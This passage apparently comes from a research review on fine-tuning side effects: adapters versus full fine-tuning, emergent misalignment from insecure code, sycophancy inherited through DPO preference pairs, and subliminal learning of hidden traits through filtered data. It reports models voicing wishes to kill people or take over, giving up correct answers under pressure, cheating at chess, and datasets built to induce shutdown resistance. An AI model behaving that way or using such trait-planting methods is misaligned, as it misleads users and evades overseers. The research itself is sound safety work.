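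The benefit carried over to unfamiliar attacks and grew with each round of training. Mou and colleagues divided their 15 types of attack into three groups and added one group at a time. Llama's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8% after the first round, 5.8% after the second and 1.5% after the third, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point overall.

They explain the small loss of ability geometrically. For each weight matrix, they compared the original's eight main input directions with those of the adapter's correction and found almost no overlap, with cosines typically below 0.1. They infer that safety training operates in a separate subspace and so has little effect on other abilities.

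The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because random directions would produce roughly the same result. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04. The original matrix also uses far more than eight directions, so a correction that barely overlaps with the main eight can still interfere with the rest. A comparison with adapters trained on 4,000 examples from finance or programming is more persuasive, because those adapters harmed Llama's general abilities more than the safety adapter did.

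### From Reddit to the news, and from engineering to cooking

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether an improvement learned on one kind of text carries over to another. They trained adapters on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In one task, they trained the models to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5 nano, acting as judge, preferred Llama's summary to a human reference.

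| Training on Reddit | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |

DPO improved Llama's score by 44.9 points on Reddit and by 42.1 points on news, so nearly all of the gain carried over. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gap between the Reddit and news scores that DPO transfers poorly, but that gap was already 29 points before training. The result depended heavily on the training stages. Another DPO run that also used only Reddit data reached 85.2% on Reddit but only 38.3% on news, barely better than SFT.

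OLMo, by contrast, stayed close to its original scores in both of its Reddit-only DPO runs, scoring between 40% and 42% on both kinds of text. The learning rate for DPO was a tenth of that for SFT, which may have been too low for OLMo. A developer who had tried the recipe only on Llama would have wrongly expected a large improvement in OLMo.

In the other task, the models were trained on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered cooking questions. Their scores differed little between the two subjects, but the style of the engineering answers had an unintended effect on the cooking answers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the original Llama answered that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After DPO on engineering answers, it answered that they soak up fat, protect the bottom of the bird and reduce the risk of smoke and fire. Karouzos and colleagues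 note that the judge often rates such answers as helpful, so this change could not be detected from win rates alone.

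## Whether results from adapters hold under full fine-tuning

Most of the trait studies described so far trained adapters, but a company that owns a model can update all its weights. Whether a finding holds under full fine-tuning depends on what the study measured. Models usually learn the training task about equally well with either method, but the side effects can differ, in one experiment by a factor of ten.

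### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Schulman compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using one dataset of instructions and one of written-out reasoning. For each setup, Schulman tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best. High-rank adapters lowered the loss along almost the same curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then improved more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

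Trait studies probably use far less data than an adapter can store. Schulman cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that training text carries about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, enough for 6 million bits. The developer's thousand cautious answers, at 200 tokens each, carry about 200,000 bits. By a stricter rule of thumb in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, an adapter needs at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. Maiya and colleagues' second training stage used about 8 million tokens, while a rank-64 adapter on all of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices has about 175 million parameters.

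Adapters on only the attention matrices performed worse at rank 256 than adapters on only the MLP matrices did at rank 128. Adapting both kinds of matrix did no better than adapting the MLPs alone. Large batches also hurt performance more with adapters than with full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. In reinforcement learning, where each attempt provides only about one bit of information, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Hugging Face reproduced Schulman's rank-1 result on SmolLM3, a model from another family.

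In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets. Full fine-tuning matched or beat the adapters' loss in all 72 matched comparisons, though the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. A lower loss meant better answers when the model, dataset and training recipe stayed the same, but this relationship did not carry over between model families. This is a further reason not to infer equal behaviour from near-equal loss.

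Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured behaviour more directly, in 18 models from seven families. They trained rank-8 adapters to make the models adopt simple traits, such as answering in a particular language or persona, and apply simple rules to a text. They then trained the same matrices without a limit on rank. Adherence to the target behaviour rose by 0.43 with the adapters and 0.44 without the limit. A low rank evidently doesn't stop a model from learning traits as simple as these, but the comparison did not cover side effects.

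### Different learning rates

Schulman found that the best learning rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. An adapter starts slowly because $B$ begins at zero, so early changes to $A$ have almost no effect. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with the best rates near $10^{-3}$ for adapters and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Their runs were short (about 80 to 310 steps at the batch sizes they used for both methods), and they lowered the rate during training, while Schulman kept it constant. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

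A poorly chosen learning rate can make adapters look worse than they are. Thinking Machines Lab warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to adapters and conclude that adapters work badly. Rates that follow the ten-to-one rule can also be wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trains classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, planned its rates by that rule, and both were four times too high. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for the adapters but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) adds that a good rate can become a poor one when the rank or scaling factor changes. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the rate separately for each method.

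### Forgetting and traces in the weights

Two papers from 2024 shaped the view that adapters and full fine-tuning behave differently. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues trained models on code and mathematics. Models trained with low-rank adapters learned less of the new subject than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their earlier abilities.

Some later results fit this pattern. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, on several tasks in sequence. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters, but the fully fine-tuned models still had higher average accuracy at the end (64.5% compared with 59.5%).

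*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traces the 2024 result to the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues had compared the methods at the single rate that was best for learning, and Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they did the same. When they varied the rate in GPT-2, they could find, for every adapter, a fully fine-tuned version that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They found a similar result for Llama 2 7B on mathematics. These findings apply to full fine-tuning that uses the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining.

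The learning rate also affects comparisons between adapter methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares standard low-rank adapters with five similar methods. Standard adapters forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings, but they forgot the most in a Qwen setting where tuning had selected an unusually high learning rate. When a trait study reports lost accuracy at a single learning rate, that rate may account for some of the loss.

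Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that adapters and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, called singular vectors. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes how adapters gave the matrix new directions that ranked high in stretch and resembled none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning did not produce these "intruder dimensions". Shrinking them restored the model's earlier behaviour, which suggests that they cause forgetting.

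An intruder appears only if the update is strong enough. Suppose the original matrix stretches its inputs by factors of up to 10, and the adapter adds a direction at right angles to the existing ones. At a strength of 2, the new direction ranks among the minor ones, but at 12 it outranks them all. *The Intruder Threshold* predicts which layers will cross this threshold and finds that they caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update in each layer reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting task performance.

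The two methods look more alike in a model's activations. Gröger and colleagues compared the change in activations for each input with the average change, and found a cosine similarity of 0.91 for adapters and 0.90 for full fine-tuning. But an adapter with random weights scored 0.84, so most of this similarity has little to do with what the models learned. The measure also compares each method only with its own average, so the two could still change activations in different directions.

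### Emergent misalignment with both methods

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that it wanted to kill people or take over the world. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model's answers harmful much more broadly. Because this off-target shift is extreme, it is a useful test of whether side effects depend on the training method.

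Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure-code answers, once with a rank-32 adapter on all matrices and once with full fine-tuning. They kept the data, prompt format, batch size and number of steps the same. They also used about 7,000 answers containing bad medical advice, where the harm is explicit in the text. They then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, and an LLM judge identified the answers that were both coherent and misaligned. The table shows these answers as a share of all answers from the instruction-tuned model.

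| Training data | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four training runs per method, and the medical figures come from one. In a later experiment, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice averaged 19.2% over three runs. The harm therefore spread under both methods with medical data, but almost only under adapters with code data.

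The code result held up in several checks. Across five runs, full fine-tuning never produced more than 0.75% misaligned answers. The adapters produced clearly more misaligned answers than a control trained on secure code in four of the runs, and only 0.12% in the other. The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning also appeared with the pretrained model, at lower rates.

The adapter's learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and full fine-tuning's was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, although Schulman advises a higher rate for the adapter. This variant of the adapter, however, multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$. With $\alpha$ at 64 and rank 32, the factor is 11.3, compared with 1 under Schulman's settings. The first updates are proportional to this factor times the learning rate, so the adapter starts about as fast as one of Schulman's at $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, between five and six times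 the full fine-tuning rate. Drake and Eberstadt also trained both methods at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with the same software, and the gap remained, at 3.5% against 0.12%.

The tenfold difference somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which can't count as misaligned under this scoring, and the fully fine-tuned model did so more often. Among coherent prose answers alone, the difference is about fourfold, with up to 1.6% misaligned after full fine-tuning and 6.6% in one of the adapter runs.

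### Distance and capacity

Among the adapters, higher ranks produced less misalignment. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one training run at each rank. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B showed no such pattern, and at most about 2% of their answers were misaligned. In Gemma 3 4B, however, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval) found that training on harmful data caused more misalignment as the rank rose.

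Drake and Eberstadt explain their results by two factors, how far the training data are from broad misalignment and how much capacity the method has. In their account, Qwen2.5-32B already has an internal direction associated with misaligned behaviour. Writing insecure code is far from broad misalignment, and reusing that direction is easier for a low-capacity method than learning the task separately. Full fine-tuning can learn the narrow task without reusing the direction. Bad medical advice is so close to general harmfulness that training on it makes the model broadly harmful under either method. On this account, an adapter trained on medical advice should also make the model broadly harmful, and a later run confirmed this.

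Drake and Eberstadt use "capacity" for a combination of rank and how far training has gone, because their rank-64 adapters always reached a lower loss than their rank-1 adapters. The effect of rank alone is therefore unknown. "Capacity" can't mean room to store the data here. If the 6,000 code answers average 300 tokens, they contain 1.8 million tokens, fewer than the parameters of even a rank-1 adapter on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The adapters also fitted the training data better than full fine-tuning, with a final loss of 0.16 to 0.17 against 0.20 to 0.22.

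Distance is also hard to measure. Drake and Eberstadt's geometric measure barely distinguished medical advice from code, so they instead use the change in training loss when they push the fully fine-tuned model along the misalignment direction. This ranked four datasets in the same order as the misalignment they caused: code, extreme-sports advice, financial advice and medical advice. How explicitly harmful the text was did not predict the order. But four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and each misalignment rate comes from a single run per model. Without a direct measure of distance, the account can also explain exceptions too easily. For example, Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to misalignment in GPT-4o.

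In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence that distance matters. In Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, they measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They also rewrote training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Part of the contrast between code and medical advice may therefore come from the format, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than coding tasks.

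Remedies that work on adapters may also fail under full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt blocked the misalignment direction while training an adapter on insecure code, 2.0% of prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. But when they steered full fine-tuning on bad medical advice away from the corresponding direction, misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. The two experiments differed in data and intervention as well as training method, so the results don't show which difference caused the reversal.

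### Results in other model families

Studies of other models also support the medical half of the result. As Drake and Eberstadt report, Turner and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning on harmful advice in models of up to 14 billion parameters. With adapters at the larger sizes, the misalignment grew with model size in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in a paper separate from their study of Gemma's frustration, found that full fine-tuning on openly harmful text also misaligned Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 12B. Neither group compared adapters with full fine-tuning on insecure code, so their results don't conflict with the difference in Qwen2.5-32B.

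There is hardly any evidence for that difference outside the one model. A single run on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a related model specialised for programming, showed a difference in the same direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter on Gemma 2 27B, the model wrote about twice as much insecure code as its control, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control. The adapter's effect was too weak to test whether full fine-tuning would remove it. They propose trying the Llama 3 family next.

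Even with adapters, training on insecure code often fails to cause broad misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on 12 open models from four families. Insecure code caused broad misalignment in both training runs for only two of them, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were among the largest. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models.

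Their results also show that misalignment depends on when training stops. In the insecure-code runs that did cause misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Two methods can therefore seem to have different side effects only because one trained the model further after it had learned the task.

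### Reading trait studies that used only adapters

If an adapter made a model warmer or more hesitant, full fine-tuning on the same data would probably do so too. The datasets are small enough for adapters to learn, and removing the limit on rank made almost no difference to the simple traits that Gröger and colleagues tested. If an adapter fails to produce a trait, that is weaker evidence that full fine-tuning would also fail, especially if the adapter was applied only to the attention matrices or its learning rate wasn't tuned.

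Findings about side effects need more caution. If Drake and Eberstadt are right about distance, side effects that closely resemble the training data should appear under both methods. The results of warmth training fit this expectation. Ibrahim and colleagues fully fine-tuned only GPT-4o, and its rise in errors was within the range of the four models trained with adapters, both on plain questions and when the user stated a false belief. However, no model received both kinds of training.

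Effects further from the training data, such as survey opinions changing a model's advice on personal quarrels, could depend more on whether the model is trained with an adapter or full fine-tuning. This is a guess from one experiment on a very different behaviour, but testing it on a small model would take little compute. The developer with a thousand cautious answers could train the same model with each method, tune each learning rate, and compare versions that are equally good at hedging when they are wrong. If the versions were instead compared after the same number of steps, one might have learned more than the other, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

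Such a test would also need many unrelated questions. If 3.4% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 50 will contain no harmful answers about 18% of the time. At rates like those in Qwen2.5-32B, 300 answers from each version would include about ten harmful ones from the adapter and one from full fine-tuning.

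## Training one model family on text written by another

The developer's thousand cautious answers come from a larger model, quite possibly one from another family. Training on them may pass on some of that model's other traits. Some of these, such as a chatty tone or frequent headings, are easy to see in the answers, but others pass through text that shows no sign of them. Baines and colleagues found that a second teacher made little difference to their personality adapters, but they were measuring traits they had asked for. Inherited traits are harder to catch because the developer may not think to test for them.

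### Sycophancy inherited from preference pairs

OLMo 3 7B became much more sycophantic during its DPO stage, although its training data contained almost no sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the model with 1,000 exam questions that it answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 different messages, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

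This would be hard to predict from the 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and both answers then comply. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers endorsed the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. Someone reading these pairs would expect training on them to make the model slightly less agreeable.

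The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to 13.6% of challenges, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B.

DPO can pick up such a difference even if no single answer shows it. Let teacher $C$ write every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers $a$ and $b$, one from each teacher, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

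$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss. Training therefore favours an answer according to how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write it, whatever the reason. Blank, Ying and colleagues approximate this quantity for sycophancy by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' sycophancy rates. For the Qwen pair, this is $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.11$. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers gives −3.11, and two equally sycophantic teachers would give 0.

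They tested this by training 15 more students on the same prompts, with answers from different pairs of teachers, each pair from one family (Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3). The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The table shows seven of the pairs. The student's sycophancy was 12.5% before training each time.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Teachers' sycophancy | Log-ratio | Student's sycophancy |
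|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | +3.11 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3%, 0.6% | +2.18 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | +0.62 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | +0.54 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.11 | 0.6% |

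(The paper's text gives 35% for the first student, but its detailed results give 38.1%.)

The students' sycophancy did not simply match that of the teachers that wrote their chosen answers. OLMo 2 7B was the most sycophantic teacher, yet its student gave in to only 17.9% of challenges. Qwen3 14B gives in to 5.3%, but its student gave in to 36.5% when the rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B. A developer who checks only the better teacher's sycophancy would therefore not know how sycophantic the student is.

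The log-ratio may not be the whole cause, because larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic. Two rows in the table help separate these influences. In OLMo 2, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and sycophancy rose when that model wrote the chosen answers, as the log-ratio predicts. But Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, and preferring the 14B model's answers still nearly doubled the student's sycophancy, so something associated with size or quality seems to contribute too.

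The rise in sycophancy also depends on how the user pushes back. None of the 11 original messages names another answer. When Blank, Ying and colleagues used messages that did, such as "No, the answer is B", the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Reversing the labels cut sycophancy to 0.6% on the original messages, but the student trained this way still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer. Reversing the labels also isn't a remedy because it trains the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

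These results probably come from full fine-tuning. Blank, Ying and colleagues kept the training setup of OLMo 3's own DPO stage, and their list of settings includes no adapter. Their learning rate of one millionth is also far below the usual rates for adapters. Their experiments therefore don't show whether training an adapter on the same pairs would transfer as much sycophancy.

The effect recurs in another family and with other preference methods. Tülu 3 8B, which is based on Llama 3.1, fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during its original DPO stage. When Blank, Ying and colleagues repeated that stage with the two Qwen teachers, the figure rose to 27.0%. On OLMo 3's data, six other preference methods produced between 32% and 45%. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, use no reference model, so the reference model can't be the source of the effect. SFT on the chosen answers alone reached only 21.3%, presumably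 because it leaves out the weaker teacher's answers.

The student reached 14.3% with 10,000 of the Qwen pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A student trained on a thousand pairs may therefore inherit very little, although an adapter with a higher learning rate could learn faster. Having one model write both answers, as Zhao and colleagues did, is safer still, because the log-ratio is then zero. Maiya and colleagues instead paired GLM's answers with the student's own, so what their students inherited could depend on how sycophantic GLM was compared with each student.

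### Keeping DPO's gains without the sycophancy

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, changed the loss instead of the data. They located a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates sycophantic replies from others. Then they added a penalty to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big]$$

Here $\nu$ measures how much the model's preference for the chosen answer depends on the sycophancy direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The most successful version of $\nu$ multiplies the activation's component along that direction by the preference's sensitivity to that component. This method, called reliance shaping, still lets the model represent sycophancy but penalises it for using that representation to tell chosen from rejected answers.

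With the penalty, OLMo 3 7B was about as sycophantic after DPO as before it, and it gained about as much on six benchmarks as it did under ordinary DPO. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. Removing suspicious pairs, penalising individual answers and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by reducing everything else the model learns from DPO.

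After training, the original direction detected sycophancy slightly less well, with its score falling from 0.981 to 0.931 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly, so training had not made the trait undetectable. Fel and colleagues tested the method against sycophancy only in OLMo models, and a developer must know beforehand which trait to block.

### Traits in lists of numbers

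In preference pairs, a reader might at least imagine that Qwen's answers contain faint traces of deference. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
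2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student from the same base model trains on the lists by SFT, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student names owls far more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the student and teacher having started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument takes a teacher whose weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait, and a student that starts at $\theta_0$. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$,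 with $\eta$ as the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,|J\Delta|^2\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers therefore moves it towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no further from them along that direction. Those weights also encode the teacher's preference for owls. In a toy experiment of this kind, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits after training only to match three meaningless outputs of its teacher on images of random noise.

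The argument fails if the student comes from another family, because its weights are not near $\theta_0$ and $\Delta$ means nothing in its coordinates. It also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the prompt changes the teacher's activations but not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the trait almost stopped transferring. Preferences for animals whose vector could not change the model's stated favourite did not transfer.

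Subliminal learning can transmit skills and behaviours as well as favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained adapters on teachers' output with every visible trace of the trait filtered out. A Qwen3.6 student trained on a letter-counting expert's answers to ordinary instructions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student was trained on number lists from a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. A third student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Teacher and student shared a base model in all three experiments.

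### Adapters and hidden traits

Feng and colleagues found that restricting how far training can move a model increased the transfer of hidden traits, although they had expected it to do the reverse. After training on 25,800 number lists from a Qwen 2.5 7B with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. Transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. Among the adapters that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, lower ranks also produced more misalignment.

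More data narrowed the gap. With 500,000 lists, adapters of every tested rank and full fine-tuning all transferred the preference strongly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues had found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo, but their standard dataset had only 10,000 lists, so their result may not be due to the training method alone. Repeating a small dataset for 40 passes worked much less well than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that a student learns this simple change first when it is restricted to low-rank updates or has too many examples to memorise.

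A stronger anchor in DPO (a larger $\beta$) had a similar effect. Feng and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on pairs from existing preference datasets, selecting those for which the prompt "You really love owls" most increased the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trained model's preference for owls. A developer therefore can't rely on a small adapter or a large $\beta$ to keep unwanted traits out.

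The figures for adapters are close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly at each rank. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. When they chose it that way, the cat and dolphin traits still transferred best at low ranks, but the owl and dog traits transferred little at any rank.

### Conflicting results between families

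The theory is fairly reassuring for a developer whose teacher and student models come from different families. Cloud and colleagues did not see a preference for owls pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Four later studies differ on how general that result is.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, each with its own vector for a trait, and checked whether this helped each model predict number lists that the other had written under the same trait. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same million lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small pretrained models, mainly Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B. They trained thousands of students and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. Draganov and colleagues (2026) used natural language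 instead of numbers, in a method they call phantom transfer. Their teacher model answered ordinary instructions under a prompt to favour something such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They then used keyword rules and an LLM judge to remove every answer that seemed to hint at the preference.

| Study | Data | Measure | Same model | Another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, Bhatia and colleagues | Number lists | Loss when predicting the lists under steering | Lower | OLMo's vectors raised it on Qwen's lists |
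| Feng and colleagues | Number lists | Answers that name cats | 57% to 80% | A few percent |
| Tang and colleagues | Number lists | Median rise in the animal's probability, among students above every control | 35.3 points (Pythia), 9.6 (OLMo) | 2.5 points |
| Draganov and colleagues | Filtered answers | Answers that name the favoured subject | Transfers | Transfers |

The first three results conflict less than they seem to. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured whether one model's vector fits another model's numbers. This is relevant to their explanation of subliminal learning, but they didn't train a student model, so the test can't rule out weak transfer through training. Feng and colleagues trained a student and found a small effect. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, and a smaller test could easily have missed the change. The Llama figures come from one run per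 setting, but two runs on a fifth of the data showed the same large gap between Llama and Qwen.

Tang and colleagues could detect even smaller effects because they measured the animal's probability directly instead of checking whether the model named it. They also tried many training settings and looked for students that exceeded every control. In transfer between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of students did, while chance would seldom have produced more than about 4%. Among students trained on numbers from their own base model, the share was 97% in Pythia and 86% in OLMo. Subliminal learning therefore does not require shared starting weights, as Tang and colleagues conclude, but sharing them makes it much stronger. The 2.5-point gain is a median over successful runs only, so the typical student gained less.

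The models also differ. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenisers, so they divide numbers into tokens in much the same way, which might make it easier for one model to learn a pattern in the other's numbers. Tang and colleagues' models had no instruction training, and most were very small by current standards. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general command of language had got worse.

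Another possible reason is that part of the signal is quite simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, depending on the animal and the model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a much larger model. Frequencies might transfer between families more easily than subtle patterns in the order of the numbers, but Tang and colleagues tested them only within a model.

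Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 combinations of different models, including between Pythia and another 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The student's texts never mentioned bears, but the teacher still gave the word a raised probability, so much of the transfer was not really hidden. When they used only the teacher's top tokens and left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

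Meaning that survives filtering probably also explains much of the transfer in natural language. In the filtered Catholicism data released by Draganov and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words and only 2% of the others. Students trained on a regenerated dataset that had passed this stricter judge named Catholicism about half as often, in a test with one run per setting. Any model family can learn what "reverence" suggests, so such traces should transfer between families much more easily than patterns in numbers.

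When the student and teacher are from different families, truly unrelated data is less of a concern than ordinary answers, where weak clues can add up over thousands of examples. If the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student's own base model, its behaviour can carry over through either kind of data.

### Ordinary-looking datasets with side effects

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, deliberately searched for such datasets. Earlier research had produced only a few dozen examples, too few to test theories about which data cause side effects. Ye and colleagues chose eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown, and looked for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that cause them. Each dataset also had to read like ordinary training data and give readers little reason to expect the side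 effect.

In one of their methods, an LLM writes a short description of a dataset and another LLM generates the examples. The researchers then train an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B on these examples and score the result. They keep the best descriptions, and an LLM makes small changes to them for the next round. This and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets. Two of the four methods, adapted from research on subliminal learning, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviour.

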